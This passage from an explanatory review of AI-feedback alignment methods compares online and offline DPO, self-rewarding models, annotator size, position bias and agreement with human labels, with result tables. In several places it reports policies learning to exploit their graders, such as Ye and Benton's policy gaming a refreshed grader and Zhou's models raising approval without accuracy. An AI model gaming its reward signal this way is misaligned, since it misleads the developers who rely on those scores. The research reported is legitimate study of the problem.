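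This separate model predicted the gold preferences better than the reward implied by an offline DPO policy, even though both started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same data. When the labels were random, the DPO policy could memorise them, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance. That could help explain why offline DPO collapsed after several passes over noisy human labels in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

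If the benefit comes from the separate model, that model's knowledge should help even without new answers. The proposed method, DP3O, therefore has the model relabel the stored pairs with probabilities, which training mixes with the original labels. Suppose the model gives the winner a 70% chance of being better. Training on only the new labels would stop pushing towards the winner when σ(β*h*) reached 0.7, while ordinary DPO would keep pushing. At the β of 0.05 used here, σ(β*h*) reaches 0.7 at *h* ≈ 17.

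| Method (2.8-billion-parameter policy) | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| DPO with fresh answers, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closes about half of the gap in win rate and a third of the gap in gold reward. The paper calls the two methods comparable, which seems generous, but it also acknowledges that fresh answers are probably part of the explanation. Other experiments also suggest that fresh answers matter. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline policy and the policies that Tang and colleagues trained on shuffled data already had labels from a separate reward model, but still fell short of online training in most tests.

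However, the results of training on fresh answers depend heavily on the labeller. When the researchers flipped 45% of the stored labels, the separate model learned almost nothing useful, and three rounds of fresh answers brought the average win rate down to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO on the same data. With a bad labeller, each new round can move the policy further in the wrong direction.

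### Imitating the stronger model

A developer with access to a strong annotator could also skip the comparisons and have it write the answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) found this simple approach hard to beat. At the time, many projects fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used feedback from the stronger GPT-4. This improved win rates on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points for most of the models tested. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts matched or beat the two-stage procedure for every model. When the first stage already used GPT-4's answers, feedback from GPT-4 added little or nothing. The same happened with Claude in place of GPT-4.

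Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reason with a problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A weak policy mostly writes answers around the 40th percentile, while a stronger teacher writes answers around the 80th. Labeling the weak policy's answers can improve it, but cannot reward good answers that the policy almost never produces. Imitating the teacher gives a better result, even though the teacher isn't optimal.

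This is a serious challenge to AI feedback in general, but less so to online feedback. The feedback step here was offline DPO on stored pairs, each with one answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model. Online training can improve a policy in steps, because an update that makes 50th-percentile answers common also makes 60th-percentile ones likely enough to be sampled. Whether it surpasses a strong teacher has to be tested, and the baseline I'd most want added to Guo and colleagues' comparisons is a policy trained to imitate PaLM 2-L.

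Sharma and colleagues also swapped the preference data of two 7-billion-parameter models, so that each trained on pairs built from the other's answers. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral 7B's. With standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points, neither difference is convincing. In this offline setting, scores depended much more on which model was trained than on which model's answers were in the pairs.

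### Scores as the training signal

OAIF reduces each judgement to a winner and a loser. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, argue that this wastes information and that the annotator should score each answer instead. Their method, DAR, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the average score from each answer's score to get an advantage, *A*, which it then rescales. It then fine-tunes the policy on all the answers, weighting each by

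weight = [π_SFT(*y* | *x*) / πₜ(*y* | *x*)]^(*a*/(*a* + *b*)) · exp( *A* / (*a* + *b*) )

Here πₜ is the policy that wrote the answers, *a* sets the penalty for diverging from the SFT baseline, and *b* sets the penalty for diverging from πₜ. The policy was Qwen2-7B, the annotator was Qwen2-72B, and GPT-4 Turbo judged how often each trained policy beat its starting model.

| Training | Labels | Summaries | Length (characters) | Helpful dialogue | Length (characters) |
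|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Human comparisons | 67.2% | 160 | 81.3% | 275 |
| Online DPO | AI comparisons | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 654 |
| Online PPO | AI scores | 65.9% | 146 | 72.9% | 185 |
| Online RLOO | AI scores | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 379 |
| Imitating the best of several samples | AI scores | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 502 |
| DAR | AI scores | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 362 |

RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The online methods all scored between 82% and 86% on harmless dialogue, while offline DPO scored 78%.

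Online DPO beat offline DPO here with different models from those Guo and colleagues used, although the comparison again changed both the labels and the answers. The evidence for learning from scores is less clear. RLOO and online DPO performed about equally well, and PPO did worse than offline DPO on two tasks even though it used fresh samples. But the methods that learned from scores needed only a third to a fifth as many annotations, and RLOO reached its win rates with much shorter answers.

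The finer detail in the scores may contribute little to DAR's lead. He and colleagues cap the weight at 20, and they got their best results in a separate test with *a* + *b* at 0.05. Ignoring the weight's first factor, an answer reaches the cap when its advantage is 0.15 standard deviations above average, and an answer 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. At these settings, DAR comes close to imitating every above-average answer and ignoring the rest.

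He and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label with human choices. Scores agreed with human choices more often than direct comparisons did, for every annotator and task they report. For the large Qwen2 model on summaries, scores agreed 75.0% of the time and comparisons 71.4%. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, by contrast, comparisons were more accurate on lunar-lander descriptions, so the better format probably depends on the task and the prompt.

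### Refreshing the grader

If preference models become outdated during training, a developer could keep a cheap one and update it with a few expensive judgements of current answers. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using Claude Opus models in place of human experts. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. In each case, a copy of the model being trained did the routine grading, and the Opus expert periodically wrote detailed critiques and scores for fresh samples.

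They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took up to about 100,000 graded samples. Without the expert's help, the small grader recovered 8% of that improvement on stories and 39% on research plans before the policy began to exploit it. Adding the expert's feedback to the grader's prompt raised the share to 35% on stories but did not help on research plans. Fine-tuning the grader on the critiques worked much better, recovering all of the improvement on stories with a third as many expert samples, or about 80% with as few as a twentieth. On research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with a tenth as many expert samples.

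Fresh grades alone were not enough. Ye and Benton also trained a grader on only the expert's scores, with as many samples as their largest run. Each refresh made the grader agree with the expert again, but within 200 steps the policy was exploiting it again. Written critiques made the grader much more robust. The main comparisons don't include a grader that received the same number of critiques at the start and none later, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from refreshing. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

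For OAIF, this suggests a compromise between querying a large annotator on every pair and relying on a fixed reward model. The large model would judge a small sample of current answers, and a smaller model would learn from its explanations.

### What automatic judges cannot show

All of these experiments depend on whatever supplied the scores. In Tang and colleagues' design, the gold model defines what counts as good, so the results show how well each method optimizes for a given set of preferences but cannot show whether people share them. The same limit applies to Ye and Benton's experiment, in which the expert both supplied the training feedback and measured the outcome.

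Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model as annotator and judge. This should have favoured the policies trained on its feedback, which makes the success of plain imitation more surprising. But a judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own, which would favour imitation.

The choice of judge model can change the measured gap between two methods, and sometimes which one scores higher. In Lanchantin and colleagues' conversation tests, offline DPO achieved 46% of online DPO's improvement when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but only 24% when GPT-4o was. On Arena-Hard, a test made of difficult user requests, online DPO scored 60.1 to GRPO's 55.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but 50.4 to GRPO's 54.3 with GPT-4o.

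Length complicates automatic scoring, as it does human rating. GPT-4 Turbo gave 250-character and 409-character summaries from He and colleagues almost identical win rates of 98%. Scores that close to the maximum make it hard to tell a good summary from a merely long one.

A judge's scores also cover only the prompts in its test, so they may not show losses on other tasks. Online DPO on chatbot conversations raised Llama's AlpacaEval score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 32.0 to 62.8, but lowered its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

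People and an automatic judge gave similar results in the one comparison they both assessed, which is some reassurance. Gemini Pro preferred Guo and colleagues' online DPO summaries to the offline ones 82% of the time, and human raters did so 78% of the time, with ties split evenly. Fresh samples also helped in mathematics, where a correct answer does not depend on a judge's taste. But a prompted annotator often misjudges which answer is correct, and an answer checker almost never does.

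## Smaller annotators, equal annotators and self-judging

Online DPO beat offline DPO by a large margin using labels from PaLM 2-L, a much bigger model than the policy. To test how much the annotator's size matters, Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR runs with smaller PaLM 2 models as annotators. The policy stayed extra-small, and Gemini Pro compared each new policy with the same four opponents.

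| Annotator | Beats SFT baseline | Beats offline DPO | Beats RLAIF | Beats RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small (the policy's size) | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

All three online policies learned from fresh samples with the same loss, so fresh samples did not make up for a weak annotator here. With the extra-small annotator, online DPO lost almost two-thirds of the time to the policy trained on stored human labels. It also lost to RLAIF, whose reward model was stale but had learned from PaLM 2-L's labels. Live feedback can still help when both methods use the same annotator, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison of direct and same-size RLAIF, but a better annotator helped more.

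Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the policy with the extra-small annotator only 0.05 points below offline DPO and slightly above RLHF. A slight but consistent preference could produce both a lopsided win rate and a small gap in scores, or Gemini Pro may have penalised something that people didn't mind. Either way, the policy fell well short of online DPO with the large annotator.

The extra-small annotator did better on helpful dialogue, where Guo and colleagues used it to train a larger policy, PaLM 2-S. Gemini Pro preferred the resulting policy to the SFT baseline 77.4% of the time and to offline DPO 59.4% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as the annotator, the figures were 92.2% and 89.3%. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one, though by less than a strong annotator can. Training with the extra-small annotator beat offline DPO here but lost to it on summaries, and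 the reason is unclear because both the task and the policy changed. Offline DPO may be easier to beat on helpful dialogue, where human raters had found it little better than the SFT baseline.

### A small annotator trained for the task

Size matters much less if the annotator has been trained to judge. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used an annotator with only 125 million parameters. They trained it with DPO on the human labels for one part of the Anthropic dialogues, then had it label the rest. For each pair, it preferred the answer with the higher implicit reward, so it was given no judging prompt. They then trained policies of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these labels with offline DPO.

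A separate reward model scored these policies as high as or higher than policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs. GPT-4 judged the two about equal for all five policies it compared, although with 100 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Replacing the annotator with a 1.3-billion or 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way made little difference. GPT-4, used as an annotator with only a prompt, was sometimes worse than the smallest model.

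This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues' result, because their annotators had no task-specific training. Tao and Li's annotator is closer to a small reward model. It applies what it learned from human labels and may even correct some of the noise in them, since its choice was the better answer nearly half the time when it disagreed with the human labeller. But it labelled stored pairs from the same collection it had trained on. In an online loop, its accuracy could fall as the model being trained changes, as with any other reward model. A developer also couldn't change its standards by rewriting a prompt.

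### Why judging can be easier than writing

Guo and colleagues explain their weak-annotator result by arguing that the annotator has an easier job than the policy. The annotator only has to choose between two finished answers, while the policy has to find a good answer among all the texts it could write. They contrast this with research on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weak model supervises a stronger one on a task that both perform, so neither has the easier job.

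Motwani and colleagues test whether a model can judge better than it writes. The model writes several answers, compares them all in pairs and picks a favourite. If the favourite is better on average than a random answer, the model passes the test. They tried this on short stories with two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and used GPT-5.2 to score the results. The chosen story beat a random one more than half the time, even with only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and it was larger for Qwen3-8B at every number.

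With two answers, as in OAIF, the expected gain in quality from picking the annotator's favourite is

gain = μ · ν

Here μ is the average quality difference between two answers from the policy. ν is how far the annotator's accuracy is above 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two answers differ by 0.2 on average, and the annotator picks the better one 70% of the time. The gain is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

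Motwani and colleagues also show that training can capture this gain. An idealised update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η · win rate), where the win rate is against the policy's own answers, and then rescales the probabilities. For small η, this raises average quality by about (η/2) · μ · ν, which is 0.002 in the example when η = 0.1. The proof requires the annotator's preference to stay the same when two answers swap order, which averaging over both orders ensures. The formula does not depend on how well the annotator writes, so it applies equally to a smaller model, a copy of the policy or a much larger model.

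The gain disappears if either factor reaches zero. μ falls if the policy starts to write near-identical answers or answers of equal quality. ν falls if the annotator can no longer tell good answers from slightly better ones, which becomes more likely as the policy improves. ν can turn negative if training leads the policy to answers that the annotator wrongly prefers. Motwani and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained story-writing policies on one criterion at a time. Stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

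Judging an answer is also no easier than producing one when the judge must solve the problem to recognise a good answer. A judge can find a story's weaknesses by reading it, but a mathematical solution can read well and be wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on their own verdicts on school mathematics, without written reasoning. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

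### A model that scores its own answers

If judging is easier than writing, a policy might improve by judging itself. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is the best-known test of this. The researchers started by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had an earlier version of the model write scores and justifications, and kept those whose ranking matched the human ranking.

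The model then ran through the following cycle twice:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times over, and the program averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on all the pairs, and the result becomes both writer and annotator for the next round.

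Under the scoring prompt, an answer can earn up to five points, added one at a time. It earns the first for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, and the third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The annotator writes a short justification before giving the total.

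The paper counts the supervised stage as an iteration, so its three iterations include only two rounds of DPO. The answers in each round come from the model as it stood at the start of that round, which makes the method closer to iterative DPO than to OAIF.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT baseline, no judging examples | – | – | 65.1% |
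| With judging examples | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one DPO round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the answers. The last column shows how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

The model improved at both jobs, but the improvement in judging came mainly from the supervised examples, which account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points. The two DPO rounds added only 3 points, which on a test set of 541 examples is modest evidence that the model was teaching itself to judge. Any improvement in judging during those rounds is still a little surprising, because none of the pairs were about judging. The researchers' explanation is that judging from a prompt is a form of instruction following, which the model was getting better at.

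Answer length is a bigger problem for the win rates, because it more than doubled over the two rounds and these win rates aren't corrected for it. The human raters who preferred the later models were the researchers, who compared answers to 50 prompts blind. Gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and reasoning than in areas such as writing and the humanities, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The paper calls its results preliminary and says the improvement will probably level off.

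### Saturation and inconsistency

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the self-rewarding method on smaller models in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and the gains levelled off quickly. They ran three rounds of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct and also reported length-corrected win rates.

| Self-rewarding rounds | Win rate | Length-corrected | Average length |
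|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| One | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| Two | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| Three | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The uncorrected win rate rises in every round, much as it did for Llama 2 70B. The corrected win rate rises about 3 points in the first round, then loses nearly all of that gain in the next two. A version that started from the weaker Mistral-7B also ended where it began, at 10.7%. Llama 2 70B may have improved more, since it was a better judge to begin with, but we can't tell from its published win rates.

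The smaller models' verdicts were also unreliable. A model trained with DPO provides two measures of preference, the verdict it gives when prompted and the reward implied by its probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that these disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, prompted verdicts were right about 50% of the time for Mistral-7B and 60% for the Instruct version. A model that judges its own samples at chance produces random labels, and further rounds of training cannot fix that.

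Their remedy trains the model to make the two kinds of preference agree, and lets it learn only from pairs on which they already agree. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate was 24.9% for Mistral-7B and 35.0% for the Instruct version, compared with 10.7% and 24.0% for ordinary self-rewarding. Training Mistral-7B with an external reward model gave 15.9%, also below the remedy's result. However, the remedy also replaces scores with comparisons, averages over two prompts and both answer orders, and penalises length. Removing the agreement training from the last round lowered the result only from 24.9% to 22.7%, so these other changes probably matter too.

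In mathematics, a larger model was not enough to make self-rewarding work. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-rewarding on versions of Qwen2.5-Math with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Over three DPO rounds, the smaller model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 51.9% to 53.1%, after a dip, while the larger model's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

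Having the model judge one step of a solution at a time worked better. At each step, the model writes six possible continuations and compares them in pairs. The best and worst form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one. A single step is easier to check than a whole solution, and comparing steps may be easier than scoring them, but the experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. The averages are also noisy. One benchmark has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by more than half a point. The models also had outside help in learning to judge, since their judging examples came from OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained on labelled solution steps.

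### A frozen copy or the current policy

In these self-rewarding experiments, the annotator changes with the policy after every round. The alternative is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the annotator. DPO already needs such a copy to calculate *h*. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) also uses it as the annotator, so self-judging requires no extra model in memory.

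*Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same arrangement on TL;DR and Anthropic's helpful dialogues. Its main model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters and at first judged no better than chance, with 45% accuracy on dialogue and 52% on summaries. Fine-tuning it as a judge on 2% of the human comparisons raised accuracy to 57% and 62%, and using all the comparisons raised it to 70% and 71%.

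But the better annotator made little difference to the policy. On summaries, a separate reward model gave the policy an average score of 3.01 when the annotator had seen 2% of the data and 2.97 when it had seen all of it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Offline DPO on the full dataset scored 2.24. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, saw steep gains from a better annotator, and the loss function may partly explain the difference. Zhai and colleagues train the policy to match the annotator's probability instead of its choice. As in DP3O, this limits how much an uncertain judgment can change the policy. When they used ordinary DPO in the same loop, it overfitted and worked poorly. Discarding the annotator's confidence, as OAIF does, may therefore be more harmful when the annotator is weak.

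Mistral-7B-Instruct could already judge summaries with 67% accuracy, so Zhai and colleagues trained it on its own judgments, without human comparisons. After training on 200 prompts with 21 answers each, the model wrote summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the starting model's 95% of the time. Self-judging also made answers longer in their experiments, which may explain part of that preference.

Motwani and colleagues provide the strongest human evidence for a frozen copy. They used their growing list of criteria to train Qwen3-4B to write stories. Three professional raters each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. Larger models gained more from judging themselves. The trained model's win rate against its own starting version, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2%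 at 14 billion.

Motwani and colleagues also varied parts of the method, again using an automatic judge. The full method beat the starting model 73.9% of the time. This fell to 69.6% when all the criteria were present from the start, and to 55.7% when scores replaced comparisons. But on health questions, scores did almost as well as comparisons. They suggest this is because health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check. The order of the writing criteria didn't seem to matter, since three random orders worked at least as well as the planned one.

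A frozen annotator cannot improve along with the policy, but adding criteria gets around this by making the annotator's instructions more demanding. With added criteria, the policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while training with scores on a fixed list levelled off within a few hundred. Self-judging still did not make up for the 4-billion-parameter model's smaller size, although training raised its win rate against Qwen3-14B from 1.8% to 27.9%. These experiments kept the annotator frozen, so they do not show whether an updating one would have done better or worse.

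There are arguments both for freezing the annotator and for updating it with the policy. *Grad2Reward* (2026) freezes it to keep the feedback consistent throughout training. *What Is Missing* (2026), in which the annotator writes a critique of what an answer lacks, compares a frozen copy with the current policy as annotator. It hypothesizes that an updating annotator keeps changing the policy's training target, so a frozen one may train the policy more stably even if it is the weaker judge. If the policy gets worse, an updating annotator may also get worse, and nothing outside the loop would correct either.

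Updating the annotator is more promising when training also targets its judgement. *SERL* (2025) rewards a single model both for its answers and for its judging. Without the reward for judging, results were worse on all three tasks. Without a correction for position bias, the annotator came to favour whichever answer was listed second. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* gives weaker support, since its annotator became slightly more accurate as it updated. Zhou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models updated in the same way but did not keep improving. For a model that judges barely better than chance, training it to judge is probably a higher priority than choosing between a frozen and an updating copy.

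Guo and colleagues' more basic objection to both versions is that self-judging forces the annotator to be the same size as the policy, while a larger annotator was much better in their experiments. A developer with access to a stronger model has little reason to use self-judging, except to save compute or avoid depending on another company's model. The developer of the strongest model available may have no better annotator to use.

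### Self-judging in released models

Some developers have used self-judging to train models they released. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having the model evaluate answers to open-ended questions and using its combined votes as feedback. The report credits this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations but includes no comparison with a model trained without it.

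*Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes a model that acts as its own annotator, comparing its answers in pairs against several lists of criteria, some general and some meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot keeps updating the annotator during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers, in the hope that better judgement on those tasks will carry over to ones without a right answer. These results provide the outside correction that a purely self-taught annotator lacks. But Kimi K2's benchmark scores reflect its whole training process, including reinforcement learning on the checkable tasks, so they cannot show how much self-judging contributed.

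*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a policy on an annotator's comparisons of its answers. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the annotator compares each answer only with its two neighbours in a ring. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer appears once in first position and once in second, so an annotator that always chose the first would give every answer one win and one loss.

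After this stage, scores rose by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench (programming), 8.8 on MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and 2.7 on a set of mathematics tests. These are selected gains, and the report also mentions regressions. The developers kept the checkpoint from step 20 to limit drift, although the annotator scored another checkpoint higher.

Even if the annotator were a copy of the policy, these figures would not isolate the effect of self-judging. The reward also covered repetition, the use of the right script and the length of the model's reasoning, and the length term alone could change results substantially. One version that the developers tried and rejected shortened reasoning by 60% and lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. To measure what self-judging adds, a developer would have to repeat the stage with the same prompts and other rewards,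 changing only the annotator.

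## How well annotators match human choices, and what prompt wording changes

Training a whole policy is an expensive way to find out whether an annotator is good enough. A quicker test is to show the annotator pairs that people have already labelled and count how often it makes the same choice. The result is the *agreement rate*:

agreement rate = (pairs where the annotator picks the answer the human picked) / (all pairs)

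The agreement calculation turns the annotator's probabilities into a single choice, so a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs from each of their three tasks and used the results to choose the prompts for their RLAIF experiments.

### Eleven prompts compared

The plain prompt tells the annotator that it is an expert rater and asks which answer is better. For summaries, the detailed prompt adds definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions a human rater would get. Either prompt can also include worked examples, or ask the annotator to write out its reasoning before the verdict. Lee and colleagues tried 11 combinations with PaLM 2-L, including these eight:

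| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Plain, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Plain, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

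Prompt wording had a modest effect on agreement with human choices. The best prompt beat the plain one by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpful dialogue and 2.7 on harmless dialogue, and each task had a different best prompt. On summaries, detailed instructions and reasoning each gave most of the gain on their own, and combining them added little. Detailed instructions didn't improve agreement on helpful dialogue, perhaps because a good summary has to meet more criteria than a helpful reply.

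Examples helped only on harmless dialogue. There the annotator has to pick the *more harmful* reply, and one example contrasts an evasive answer about embezzlement with an answer that explains how people do it. Such examples may show the annotator what counts as harmful, which the question alone doesn't define. On summaries, Lee and colleagues tried ten random examples to check whether they had picked a bad one. The best reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no example. Eight examples lowered agreement by 7.6 points, even though the prompt still fitted in the annotator's context window.

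Many of the smaller differences in the table could be noise. If two prompts produce different labels on 10% of 3,500 pairs, the difference between their agreement rates has a standard error of about half a percentage point. By that measure, the 1.9-point gain on summaries is probably real, though picking the best of 11 prompts on the same pairs will have exaggerated it a little.

Guo and colleagues used the detailed prompt without reasoning for OAIF, which lowered agreement on summaries by 0.6 points. Rationales averaged 61 tokens in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so omitting them over 512,000 queries saves about 31 million generated tokens.

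### Annotator size and position bias

Changing the annotator's size mattered far more than changing its prompt. Lee and colleagues gave three sizes of PaLM 2 the detailed summarisation prompt with reasoning. They also showed each model every pair in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times, which means it contradicted itself by picking a different answer each time.

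| Annotator | Agreement | Same position both times | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2-S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2-XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

The extra-small model gave opposite verdicts on more than half the pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. Averaging over both orders still produces a label for these pairs, but the label depends on which verdict had the higher probability.

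A rough estimate of this effect assumes that the averaged label is no better than a coin flip whenever the two verdicts conflict. The overall agreement rates then imply that, on the remaining pairs, the models matched people 84%, 80% and 79% of the time, from largest to smallest. Most of the extra-small model's deficit would come from pairs where position outweighed content. The true gap in judgement is probably wider, because the pairs on which a weak model stays consistent are likely to be the easiest.

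The direction of the bias also changed with model size, so a fixed correction for first-position bias measured in one model could worsen the bias in another. Querying with the responses in both orders works regardless of the bias's direction.

### How much agreement is possible

The annotator matched human choices 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other on TL;DR (73% to 77%). Lee and colleagues conclude that their annotator does well in absolute terms.

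A simple model shows how an annotator can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose each pair has one answer that most people would choose. A human labeller picks it with probability *q* and the annotator with probability *a*, independently. They agree when both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = *q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · (1 − *a*)

If two people agree 73% of the time, each picks the majority's answer with a probability *q* of about 0.84. An annotator that always picked the majority's answer would then agree with a single labeller 84% of the time, the maximum under these assumptions. An annotator with 78% agreement would pick the majority's answer with a probability *a* of about 0.91. On the Anthropic dialogues, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time, which gives a maximum of about 76% by the same calculation. The best prompts reached 69% and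 72%. These estimates are only a guide because real pairs vary in difficulty, and people and models share some biases.

The comparison on summaries also favours the annotator, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, with a rating in the top two or bottom two points of a nine-point scale. People would probably agree on such pairs more than 73% to 77% of the time, so the annotator's 78% could well be below human level on them. The dialogue sets had no such filter, which may be one reason for their lower rates.

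### Better agreement and better policies

A higher agreement rate is useful only if it leads to a better policy. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies that differed only in the annotator's prompt. Raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt and reasoning over the plain-prompt policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. The prompt with the higher agreement rate also produced the preferred policy, but one comparison is weak evidence of a general rule.

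The reward model trained on the better labels matched held-out human choices less often, at 74.2%, than the one trained on plain-prompt labels, at 77.9%. A developer who chose the more accurate model would have ended up with the worse policy.

| Source of labels | Label agreement | Reward model accuracy | Policy beats SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, plain prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
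| PaLM 2-L, detailed with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% and 71% |
| PaLM 2-XS, detailed with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% and 74% |

The last column comes from several rounds of human rating, and where a row has two figures, each is from a different round. Differences of a few points between rows are therefore not reliable. The extra-small annotator's labels agreed with people 15 points less often than the large model's, yet raters liked the policy trained with its labels almost as much. One explanation is that a reward model averages over tens of thousands of labels, so scattered mistakes partly cancel.

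In OAIF the relationship was uneven in a different way. In Guo and colleagues' summarisation runs, going from the extra-small annotator to the small one raised agreement by 11 points and the win rate against offline DPO by 11. Going from small to large raised agreement by only 4 points, but the win rate by 35. (Lee and colleagues measured these agreement rates with reasoning, which OAIF leaves out, so the match is not exact.)

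An agreement rate counts mistakes without distinguishing between kinds, so two annotators that both score 75% can affect training differently. Random mistakes weaken the training signal but leave it pointing towards better answers. If the mistakes instead come from a preference for confident-sounding summaries, the policy can learn to sound confident.

The pairs used to measure agreement also differ from the ones an OAIF annotator labels. OAIF pairs come from a single policy, so they are likely to be more alike than the stored TL;DR pairs, and they change as the policy improves. Agreement on stored pairs may therefore overstate how well the annotator matches human choices during training. Researchers could test this directly by having people label 300 fresh pairs at each of several checkpoints. Each agreement estimate would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, small enough to detect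 a large decline.

### Reasoning before the verdict

One written rationale helps a little, but averaging over many reduced agreement with human choices. Lee and colleagues tested this technique, called self-consistency, which was already known to improve language models' reasoning. They sampled 16 rationales for each order of each summary pair and averaged the resulting probabilities. Agreement was 78.0% with a single rationale written at temperature zero, 76.2% with 16 rationales at a temperature of 0.3, and 72.8% with 16 at 1.0.

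Using 4 rationales instead of 16 changed the result by no more than 0.4 points. If random variation between rationales were the cause, 16 should have been clearly better than 4. A more likely cause is that rationales are worse on average at higher temperatures, which averaging cannot fix.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, a Reddit user adopted kittens with a parasite and wants the agency to pay. One summary names the parasite as Giardia, which Lee and colleagues count as an invented detail. At temperature 0, the annotator's rationale describes that summary as accurate. At temperature 1.0, the rationale favors the other summary and wrongly credits it with mentioning Giardia. Neither rationale identifies the detail as invented.

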